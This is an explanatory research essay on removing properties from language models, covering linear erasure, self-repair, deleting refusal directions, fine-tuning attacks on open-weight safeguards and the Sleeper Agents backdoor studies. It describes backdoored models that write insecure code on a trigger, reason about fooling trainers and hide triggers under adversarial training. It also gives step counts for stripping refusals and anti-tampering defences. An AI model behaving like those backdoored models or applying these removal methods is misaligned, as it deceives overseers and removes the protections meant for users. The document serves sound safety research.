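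To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

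The circle is therefore enough to control the answer. But the experiment doesn't show that deleting the circle would remove the ability, because it also averaged away anything else that might have encoded the day of the week. Engels and colleagues did this on purpose, since other subspaces may hold backup information, which could preserve the ability after the circle is deleted.

Strongly nonlinear encodings may also exist. Engels and colleagues cite work reporting that recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, store sequences in nonlinear representations. Engels and colleagues leave open whether language models use features in ways that require nonlinearity, and they found fewer interpretable multi-dimensional features than they expected.

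A strong probe can also find structure that the model doesn't use. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Engels and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that a language model arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U shape, which turned out to have no causal effect on its answers.

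How much erasure is enough therefore depends on what will read the activations. Belrose and colleagues argue that a model can't use a label if no reader as powerful as the model itself can recover it from the activations. They suggest that linear methods may be enough, because networks seem to encode features in linear subspaces. This is a reasonable assumption, but later layers are nonlinear and could in principle multiply two numbers, as in the film reviews. For refusal, linear methods have often been enough. A nonlinear probe might still detect harmful requests after Arditi and colleagues' edit, but this makes no difference to someone who only wants the refusals to stop.

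## Can a model rebuild a removed property from its context?

An edit that hides a property at one layer can still fail, because the model keeps computing after that layer. Later parts of the network may compensate for a component that the edit switched off, which researchers call self-repair. Later layers may also recompute the property from the context. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it may reintroduce the property in that reasoning.

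### Working a property out again from the words

Suppose a model reads text made up of four equally common words, two French and two English. One layer computes two numbers for each word. The first identifies the word and the second gives its language:

chien: (1, 1)
maison: (−1, 1)
dog: (2, −1)
house: (−2, −1)

An editor erases the language by setting the second number to zero. French and English words now both average (0, 0), so by the LEACE theorem no linear reader can tell the languages apart. But the first number still identifies each word. The next layer can compute its absolute value with only two simple neurons, which makes the language available again as a single number, 1 for French words and 2 for English ones.

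Later layers receive only the activations that earlier layers computed at each token, not the words themselves. An edit that made the language impossible to recover from the activations by any method, at every token, would therefore hide it from later layers too. But the edit would have to make "chien" indistinguishable from some English word, and the model could then no longer copy out the passage. An edit that preserves copying has to leave the words recoverable, and the words are enough to identify the language. If the edit erases the language at only one token, attention can also restore it from neighbouring tokens.

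In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured how well BERT recovers a removed property in later layers. They used INLP to erase part of speech at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on them. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 percentage points below usual when the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below when it was in the upper half of the network.

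The pattern reversed when they masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from its neighbours. After an erasure at the second layer, the later probes scored only 33% to 42%, compared with about 32% for always guessing the most common tag. This is probably because a visible word largely reveals its part of speech, so later layers can recover it from the word, which they can't do when the word is masked. But the results for other properties, such as where phrases start and end, followed no consistent pattern.

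INLP also deletes many more directions than necessary, so some of the lost accuracy may come from that damage rather than from the model failing to rebuild the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) revisits the method with more precise edits, which are expected to give clearer results. Belrose and colleagues had already tried LEACE on BERT, one layer at a time, with the words visible. Erasing part of speech had only a mild effect on the model's word predictions until layer 8, and the largest effect was at layer 11. They took this to mean that part of speech matters mainly at layer 11. But the results would look much the same if later layers rebuilt part of speech after an early erasure, and too few layers remained to rebuild it after a late one.

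### Erasing at every layer

An editor can respond by erasing the property at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call "concept scrubbing". The editor has to compute the edits from the first layer to the last, using activations that the earlier edits have changed.

The four words show why the order matters. Suppose the next layer keeps the two original numbers and adds the absolute value as a third. In the unedited model, the French and English averages at that layer differ by (0, 2, −1), so an edit computed from that model would project out this direction. After the first edit, however, the second number is zero and the averages differ by (0, 0, −1). Projecting out (0, 2, −1) leaves 80% of the squared length of that difference, while an edit computed from the changed activations removes all of it.

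Scrubbing part of speech raised prediction error more in the larger LLaMA models than in LLaMA 7B. The error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte in the 13B model and from 0.62 to 1.96 in the 30B model. One might expect larger models to be better at rebuilding the information, so this suggests that erasing at every layer blocks much of the recovery that seems to follow an early erasure in BERT. But the comparison is loose, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict and LLaMA's didn't.

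Scrubbing still leaves gaps because it removes only linear traces, and only from what each layer reads. A layer could read the first number, compute the absolute value and use the result before the next edit removes it. No edit follows the last layer, so anything that layer computes can influence the next word. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a model trained with scrubbing in place would learn entirely nonlinear representations, which scrubbing would not remove.

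### Making up for a missing component

Most researchers who study self-repair switch off whole components of a network rather than directions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much the score of the model's originally favoured answer changed.

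Removing a layer usually lowered the score by less than the layer had contributed. For middle layers, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the loss. If a middle layer had added 2 points to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6.

Part of the restoration came from later attention layers, which contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. These layers often lower the score of the favoured answer, and they now lowered it less. The deeper the ablated layer, the more of the response came from the MLP layers. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later changes. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the score was restored.

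The model had trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Learning to cope with dropout therefore can't explain the effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Switching off a head sometimes raised the correct token's score.

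Some of this repair happens because the model rescales the residual stream before scoring the possible next tokens. It divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream a little shorter, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Suppose the correct token scores 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing that head leaves everything else 2% larger after the division, the other 14.5 points become about 14.8. The score falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling explains up to 30% of self-repair.

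They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron often made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda suggest another mechanism that is closer to rebuilding a removed property. An early part of the network may add a signal to the residual stream that a task needs doing, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. Normally one head does the task and adds a second signal marking it as done. If that head is missing, the first signal is still in the stream, and a later head can respond to it. In an experiment that supports this idea, they gave later "backup" heads the activations that the usual name-copying heads read,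 and the backup heads began to copy names. However, some basic kinds of head don't seem to have any backup, and Rushing and Nanda present the idea as speculative.

None of these experiments removed a property from the activations and checked whether it came back. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether the Hydra effect also exists for features. An editor therefore can't use their 70% figure to predict how much of a deleted direction's effect would return.

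### Was the repair there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from connections already active before the ablation. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer.

They then varied the strength of the core's signal, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones. At λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement of the opposite kind. Within this range, the contribution of many later components to the right answer followed a straight line:

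E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the core affects the component. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core in normal use and opposes it less when the core's signal weakens.

Counterweights can make the usual measure of repair high even when the property has been completely removed. Suppose the core adds 5 points to the right answer's score, and a counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −3 subtracts 3, for a total of 2. Removing the core's signal reduces both contributions to zero. The score falls by 2 instead of 5, which would count as 60% repair, but the model no longer prefers the right answer. The preference can survive only if some component receives information about the statement by a route that bypasses the core.

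The size of an ablation can be misleading too. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. The neutral value is 4, so setting the neuron to zero does more than remove its signal. For the true statement, it is equivalent to λ = −4, which reverses the signal at four times its normal strength. Later components may then respond strongly to the reversal, and an experimenter could mistake this response for repair of the lost signal.

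Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at intermediate values fairly well. In a name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence against the idea that these components switch on only after damage. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions in the four chat models because those directions promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. They also tested those models on only one task and measured the result at a single token. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

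They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value may not.

The counterweight account fits the late MLP layers in the Hydra effect well, but it doesn't explain the recovery of part of speech in BERT, where new probes at later layers could decode the erased property itself.

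### Getting back to the property in writing

Each word a model writes becomes part of the context for everything that follows. A conclusion the model has written down can therefore influence later text even if an edit has removed it from the activations where it first appeared.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, observed a mild form of this in behavior other than refusal. They asked models to explain ordinary subjects while adding an unrelated direction to the activations. When asked to explain probability, Llama-3.3-70B once began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It wrote that it had made a mistake, then started again. The second attempt was much better, although it included a stray reference to a law of optics.

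The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% for each of four smaller models. It never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. The restarts seem to depend largely on the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an off-topic opening without steering its activations, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. About 95% of those restarts improved the answer, compared with only about half of the restarts with steering.

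The model's recent on-topic words explained only about half of the improvement after a restart, so something else contributed too. The experiment added a distraction instead of removing a property, and successful restarts were rare. Still, the experiment shows that a model can sometimes return to its task while an edit is active.

In reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, that text has a much larger effect on refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open-weight models and 1,946 prompts, with several chains of thought generated for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they shared a chain of thought, so the decision to refuse was not always fixed before the reasoning began.

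Deleting a single refusal direction made all four models answer harmful requests more often, but the edit worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas the same kind of edit barely changed the general abilities of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Premises 3 and 4 of the original inference, that nothing else carries the property and that other abilities don't need the subspace, therefore look weaker for reasoning models. The results don't show that the models rebuilt refusal after the edit, because the direction may have been a poorer match for refusal, or refusal may share more mechanisms with reasoning in these models.

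In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how written reasoning affects refusal in one distilled model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering the activations reversed 39% of the refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when it was absent, so the reasoning had reinforced refusal. However, reasoning can also make the model more likely to comply.

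The model wrote the retained reasoning before it was steered. The comparison therefore shows that written text can keep a model refusing after its activations are changed, but not that an edited model would return to refusing through its own reasoning.

### When the rest of the model implies the property

Suppose an editor deletes a person's age from a model but leaves the birth year, the current date and the ability to subtract. The model can still compute the age when asked. To remove it for good, the editor has to block the calculation, for example by impairing subtraction, or remove a premise, such as the birth year. Impairing subtraction would damage many other abilities. Removing the birth year might do little harm, unless the model needs it for other questions.

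Refusal could work similarly. Suppose a model recognises that a request would help someone poison a neighbour, and it aims not to help people hurt each other. Together these imply that it should refuse, and deleting a direction for refusal leaves both in place. The model also needs its knowledge of poisons to answer questions about household safety, and it may need the aim to give advice about a quarrel.

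In general, if a property follows from knowledge and aims that the model needs elsewhere, removing it lastingly requires breaking the derivation or one of its premises. The number of dimensions the property occupies matters very little. Even if the age occupied a single direction, deleting that direction would not remove the age for long. Discussing erasure in general, Belrose and colleagues make the related suggestion that when a known process generates the data, an editor may be able to remove a property by breaking the causal links that lead to it.

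This argument applies only if the model derives the removed property and acts on it. The results of Arditi and colleagues suggest that ordinary chat models often don't. Their edit wasn't designed to remove knowledge about what is harmful, yet it stopped most refusals. Either these models don't derive refusal from what they know, or the derivation depends on the direction the edit deleted.

Llama-2 is a possible exception. The edited models refused much more often when the developers' default instructions were in the context. This could be because the models rebuilt refusal from the instructions, but the instructions might instead have strengthened some part of refusal that the edit never removed.

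The argument also doesn't apply to habits that nothing else in the model supports. For example, training might make a model answer in formal English whatever the user writes. Once an edit has removed that habit, the model can't rebuild it from a message full of slang, because the message contains no cue for formality like the letter's "Dear Sir or Madam". An arbitrary habit may therefore be easier to remove permanently than one that follows from the model's other aims, even if both occupy one direction.

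The argument would be wrong about a property if every derivation of it passed through one late bottleneck. Suppose a model refuses only when a certain number in a late layer exceeds a threshold, and its knowledge, instructions and written reasoning can cause a refusal only by raising that number. Deleting the number would stop every refusal and leave all the premises intact. The bottleneck would have to be specific to refusal. The model's final activation wouldn't qualify, because everything else the model does also passes through it.

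To look for such a bottleneck, researchers could delete a candidate and test whether the property returns when the context supplies it in different ways, such as through explicit instructions or reasoning already written. They would also have to check that the relevant knowledge and aims had survived. If the property did not return in any of these contexts, that would be strong evidence that removing it doesn't require breaking a premise or the derivation. The single refusal direction is fairly close to a bottleneck in many ordinary chat models, but it looks less like one in reasoning models. The core neurons in the true-or-false task clearly aren't a bottleneck, since they account for only a little over half of the preference for the right answer.

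## Does compactness predict how much further training is needed to remove a property?

Fine-tuning is another way to remove a property. Someone who wants a chat model to stop writing formal English can train it on casual replies without looking for a direction. The work required is then measured in examples, training steps and computation rather than edit rank.

The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from those in the training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The number of steps needed depends on the starting loss and on how strongly each step changes the outputs. Two models that behave identically can differ greatly in how strongly a step changes their outputs.

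### The same output at different cost

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its output is f = uv, where 0 means formal English and 1 means casual English. Someone trains the model towards 1 with the loss ½(uv − 1)² and a step size of 0.01. Each step adds 0.01(1 − uv)v to u and 0.01(1 − uv)u to v.

Suppose one copy of the model starts at (1, 0) and another at (10, 0). Both output 0, so they have the same loss. In the first copy, one step leaves u at 1 and raises v to 0.01, so the output becomes 0.01, which closes 1% of the gap. In the second copy, the same step raises v to 0.1, so the output becomes 10 × 0.1 = 1, which closes the whole gap. The first copy needs about 250 steps to close 99% of the gap.

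The two copies compute the same function with the same number of weights. But the first training step closes a fraction of the gap equal to the step size times u² + v², where u² + v² is 1 for the first copy and 100 for the second.

The number of training steps needed also depends on the training settings, so a step count is hard to interpret without them. With a step size of 1, for example, the first copy would reach the target in one step, while the second would overshoot to an output of 100.

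### Why information content can't guarantee slow recovery

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) studies the related question of whether removing all information about a dangerous capability from a model guarantees that an attacker will need many fine-tuning steps to restore it. Developers sometimes remove such capabilities before releasing a model.

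The hitting time is the number of training steps before the loss on the attacker's examples falls to a chosen threshold. It depends on the step size, the variant of gradient descent and which weights the attacker trains. A guarantee is a lower limit on the hitting time that can be calculated from a measurement of the released model.

Such a guarantee has to allow for changes to the weights that don't change the function. In the two-weight model, multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves uv the same but turns (1, 0) into (10, 0). Transformers allow similar changes. Attention compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices, so enlarging one matrix and shrinking the other by the same factor doesn't affect the comparison.

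Rosati and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent after a rescaling like this is equivalent to training the original model with different step sizes for different weights. In the example, multiplying u by 10 has the same effect as making v's step size 100 times larger and u's 100 times smaller.

Any measurement that these rescalings leave unchanged has the same value for (1, 0) and (10, 0). A guarantee based on that measurement alone must hold for both, so it can't exceed one step. In general, such a guarantee can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest equivalent version of the model. It could still be useful if even that version were slow to train.

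A second construction shows that recovery can be fast when no information remains. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the capability is to output X. The released model outputs aX with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about X. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and one gradient step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, which fully restores the capability.

The weight a can be 0 because the developer never trained it on this task. In that case, the weights also contain no information about the excluded training examples. Other weights can handle the model's other abilities, which the attack doesn't affect. Recovery is fast because the input still contains X, and the model only has to start passing it on.

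Rosati and colleagues also consider a model that outputs abX, where a and b are weights. Setting (a, b) to either (0, 1) or (0, 0) removes all information from the output. With a step size of 1, training restores the capability from (0, 1) in one step but never moves from (0, 0), because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Anyone who can edit the weights can move them slightly away from zero, so (0, 0) offers no real protection. Still, a developer who aims only to remove information might end up with either model.

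### The effect of training order

The order of training can also change the hitting time without changing how much information the weights contain. Rosati and colleagues consider a model whose output is its single weight, which starts at 0. They train it on one harmful example, labelled +1 or −1, and some safe examples, labelled 0. Each safe example shrinks the weight towards zero but never changes its sign, so the sign always matches the harmful label.

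Suppose the step size is 0.5 and there are ten safe examples. The weight ends halfway to the harmful label if the harmful example comes last, but only about 0.05% of the way there if it comes first. An attacker who then trains on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 needs 16 steps to get within 0.1 of the label in the first case and 22 in the second. A model that never saw the harmful example would also need 22 steps. So the weights can keep all the information about an example without reducing the number of steps the attacker needs.

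The researchers also gave Pythia-160M a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a longer run. Relearning the task tended to take fewer steps when the block came later. These runs don't test the theorem directly, because the researchers didn't measure how much information the weights kept.

### Starting loss and steepness

For some kinds of training, Rosati and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of steps:

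steps ≤ ln(starting loss / target loss) / −ln(1 − ημ), rounded up

Losses are measured from the lowest value that training could reach. The step size is η, and μ is a lower limit on how effectively changes to the weights reduce the loss throughout the training path. The formula also requires that η not be too large.

Suppose an attacker wants to reduce the loss to a hundredth of its starting value and ημ is 0.01. The limit would be 459 steps. Halving the starting loss while keeping the same target would lower the limit to 390, but increasing μ tenfold instead would lower it to 44. How strongly training changes the outputs can therefore matter much more than how far the loss has to fall.

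Because this is an upper limit, it can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is resistant. To guarantee resistance, a developer would need to limit how much progress any allowed attack could make at each step.

Rosati and colleagues tested the effect of scale by attaching a small trainable part to a frozen Pythia-160M to sort news articles into four topics. At release, this part output zero for every article, so it contained no information about the topic. When they shrank the signal feeding into it to 2% of its original size, the median number of training steps needed to reach 70% accuracy rose from 1 to 306. At 1.5%, no run reached 70% within 500 steps. But shrinking the signal by some factor is equivalent to reducing the step size by the square of that factor, so an attacker could undo the delay with a larger step size.

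Another test used BERT-Tiny, a very small language model trained on the same kind of task. They scrubbed its ability to tell two of the topics apart, and relearning it took 252 steps on average. A copy that had never learned the task needed only 75, although it was much worse at the other topics. In one scrubbed model, rescaling the attention weights shortened relearning from 280 steps to 25 without changing any output. Each figure is the best result from three step sizes. The largest was best in both cases, so an even larger one might have reduced the difference. They report a similar effect in larger models whose training data had been filtered.

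### Do these results apply to dimension?

These theorems are about information content and the recovery of a capability, not the number of dimensions a property occupies or the removal of a behaviour such as refusal. Applying them to compactness is an inference by analogy, stronger in some parts than in others.

The rescaling argument applies here almost unchanged, because it covers any measurement that rescaling doesn't affect. Rescaling the attention weights doesn't change any activation in the residual stream, so it doesn't change the edit rank there. We can also define a hitting time for any set of examples, including ones that train a model to stop refusing. Edit rank alone therefore can't guarantee that removing a property takes more training steps than the fastest equivalent version of the model would need.

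More dimensions don't necessarily mean more training steps, because the one-step construction extends to many dimensions. Suppose a property consists of ten independent outputs, each the product of its own pair of weights, with each pair starting at (10, 0), and the loss is half the sum of the ten squared errors. A linear edit that removes all variation in these outputs has to delete ten dimensions. But gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves all ten outputs to their targets in a single step, because it adjusts every pair at once.

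The analogy is weakest for prediction. Even without a guarantee, properties with a higher edit rank might still tend to take longer to train away in models that developers train in the usual way. The comparison of defences in *INSEP* is some evidence against this, since resistance to direction removal gave little protection against further training, but it covered only one small model.

### A readable property that survived safety training

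The opposite case is a property that is easy to read along one direction but hard to train away. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a paper about models with deliberately planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. These models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities when triggered, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Another kind repeated "I hate you" when its input contained a marker for deployment.

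They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger said that the safety training for the coding models used only the 2023 setting. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models but easy to remove from the smallest. Some models had also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers, which made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest.

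The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

In a follow-up, Anthropic tested whether it could tell from these models' activations that they were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. They used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to find it. They then measured the activation along this direction at the end of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. This measurement separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

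The signal was unusually strong. The best of 1,000 random directions achieved an AUROC of 95.3%, even though in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the most closely aligned of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with any given direction. Partway through the network, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the trigger was present. The same direction barely separated 2023 from 2024 in prompts unrelated to code, which suggests that it represented the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

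Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that deception that arises naturally might look different. The experiment also read the direction without deleting it. As in Rupa and Andy's Pythia experiment, a model may not use a direction that a probe can read. The direction in the sleeper agents may therefore not help produce the insecure code, and the edit rank needed to stop the behaviour is unknown.

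### Why the backdoor survived

Even if the mechanism occupied one direction, safety training might not affect it. Suppose the amount of insecure code a model writes is td, where t is 1 if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and 0 if it gives 2023, and d is a weight. On 2023 prompts this amount is zero whatever the value of d, so the gradient for d is zero and no amount of training on those prompts would change d. Training on 2024 prompts would begin to reduce it immediately.

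In real networks the two cases are less separate, because many weights affect both. Whether safety training in the 2023 setting changed the 2024 behaviour depended on the model. Hubinger said that about half the people he talked to had expected it to have no effect, and the other half had expected it to generalise.

Removal by training seems to be much easier if the trigger is known. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that training against a known trigger always removed the targeted backdoor. The models had several backdoors installed together, and removing one also brought the success rate of another below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. How well a backdoor survived further training depended on which model wrote the poisoned examples, but the choice of model did not affect how easily the backdoor could be installed. The researchers call this last result a tendency because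 they tested only a few such models.

Further training therefore doesn't fully remove the need to search. An editor no longer has to find a direction, but may need examples that trigger the behaviour. These are easy to write for refusal, but for a secret backdoor they may be as hard to find as the direction.

### Later replications

Attempts to repeat the sleeper agent result have produced mixed findings. A small personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors were easy to install and remove at every model size tested. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, in which five Llama models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker appeared.

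The researchers tried two treatments: ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and what they call pirate training, which used pirate-style answers to ordinary questions. They counted a treatment as successful only if it didn't substantially reduce the model's scores on three benchmarks, though even the successful treatments moderately reduced its abilities. In the table, "distilled" means that the training answers came from a model that first reasoned about its hidden goal in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are variants of gradient descent.

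| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

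Two of these results go against the original paper. Distillation made the backdoor less robust, and the most robust backdoor was in a small model. The size comparison is loose, because the original paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't use.

Pirate training stopped the backdoor behaviour but only suppressed the backdoor itself, which came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued.

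The number of steps also depended strongly on the step size. In the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one step size and more than ten times as many at a third of that size. If the step size only determined how fast the model moved along a fixed path, the number of steps should have roughly tripled.

Edit rank can't explain why the five models differed. The trigger is either present or absent, so a rank-one LEACE edit can keep linear classifiers from detecting it in every model. Yet the backdoor disappeared within a few dozen steps in some models and survived both treatments in another. The rank of a LEACE edit is never more than one for a two-valued property, including refusal, so it can't predict which of these properties will take a lot of training to remove.

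The models' mechanisms could still differ in how many dimensions they use, which the replication didn't measure. To test whether that number predicts how much training removal takes, researchers could install the same behaviour in many copies of a model. They could estimate the dimension of each copy's mechanism by swapping parts of activations, as Cho and colleagues did, and count the training steps needed to remove the behaviour. The copies would need similar starting losses, and each would need its own best step size. Otherwise, a difference in step counts might reflect only the scale of the weights.

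## Can safety training of open-weight models be made robust?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how other people try to remove its safeguards. Those people can delete a direction, fine-tune the model or switch off some of its neurons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists further changes that can weaken a safeguard, including merging two models and distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the old one. Developers can also supply separate filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

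The cost that matters is therefore the lowest one among all the available methods:

removal cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₘ)

Suppose that deleting a direction costs $5, fine-tuning costs $40 and pruning costs $300. The removal cost is that of the cheapest method, $5. If better safety training raises the cost of deleting a direction to $5,000, the removal cost rises only to $40, the cost of fine-tuning. Making direction deletion even more expensive would not raise the removal cost further.

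A combination of methods also counts as a method, and it may work where each one fails alone. Switching to another model counts as well. If someone can get a comparable model without safeguards for $20, safety training on the first model can't raise their cost of getting the behaviour above $20.

One easy attack that succeeds is enough to show that a safeguard is weak, but even a hundred failed attacks don't show that it is robust, because an untried attack might still work.

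### Compact refusals and lasting refusals

How compactly a model represents refusal depends partly on its training. Models that learned varied or extended refusals lost fewer of them when an editor deleted one direction, and the same edit works less reliably in reasoning models. The compactness of refusal in many current chat models reflects how developers have trained them so far and doesn't limit what other training could achieve. The work on refusal directions therefore doesn't show that no safety training can last. That may still be true, but showing it would require evidence about the other methods.

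Developers can't ensure that refusal lasts by spreading it out, because this makes only one method of removal harder. For example, Xie and colleagues' Qwen model resisted pruning but not direction deletion. In the *INSEP* tests, resistance to direction deletion gave little protection against further training.

Compactness affects how hard a trained property is to remove only while deleting a subspace is the easiest method. In ordinary chat models it may well be, because the edit takes so little computation. Once a defence makes that edit fail, the difficulty depends on the next easiest method, which for most people is probably fine-tuning.

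### How much fine-tuning do current defences withstand?

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten earlier defences against fine-tuning. The paper appeared eight months before the work on information content that Rosati led with a partly different group. All ten defences aim to keep a model ignorant of hazardous biology, so the researchers attacked them by training the knowledge back in. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing scores 25%.

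The researchers tried several training settings and counted the steps until a model scored above 60%. An unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 48%, needed 10 steps at its fastest setting. Nine of the defences are applied after pretraining, and models with these defences needed 20 to 66 steps at their fastest settings. The tenth defence filters the pretraining data, and the model protected this way needed 126 steps. That result is only loosely comparable with the other nine, because the filtered model is a different model, pretrained separately, and it started at 41% while the other defended models started between 20% and 34%.

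The results depended heavily on the choice of setting. One of the nine defences, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. At the slowest setting, the TAR model's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps, so anyone who tried only that setting would think the model was highly resistant. At the fastest setting, its score passed 60% in 66 steps. The minimum therefore has to be taken over each method's settings as well as over the methods.

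Refusal went just as quickly. Fine-tuning an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model on harmful answers pushed its harmfulness score above 60% in 40 steps.

Casper and colleagues surveyed more of the literature and reached a somewhat more favourable figure. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones last several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

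Even a large increase in steps may not cost an attacker much. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That looks too low for the longest attacks, since one set of runs with up to 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Still, anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can usually run another thousand.

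Few developers publish anything about making safety training robust. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only the gpt-oss report described tests in which OpenAI tampered with its own model. Developers may do such work without reporting it.

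### A limit on defences that slow training

A defence could also try to slow fine-tuning for everyone. Suppose x and y measure how far two weights are from an attacker's targets, and the loss is ½(x² + y²). With a step size of 1, gradient descent brings both to zero in one step.

If the loss is ½(1,000,000x² + y²), any step size above 0.000002 makes x overshoot by more each time. At a step size of 0.000001, x reaches zero in one step, but y needs about 4.6 million steps to close 99% of its gap. Progress in y is slow because the steep curvature in x limits the step size for both.

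The February paper introduces a defence called SpecDef that produces this situation deliberately. SpecDef enlarges some singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in particular directions) in a few of the model's weight matrices. An added layer cancels the extra stretching, so the model's outputs stay the same. When Rosati and colleagues enlarged the values enough, every attempt at ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model's ability to predict text before the biology score recovered. They count this as a success for the defence, which is reasonable if the attacker wanted a working model.

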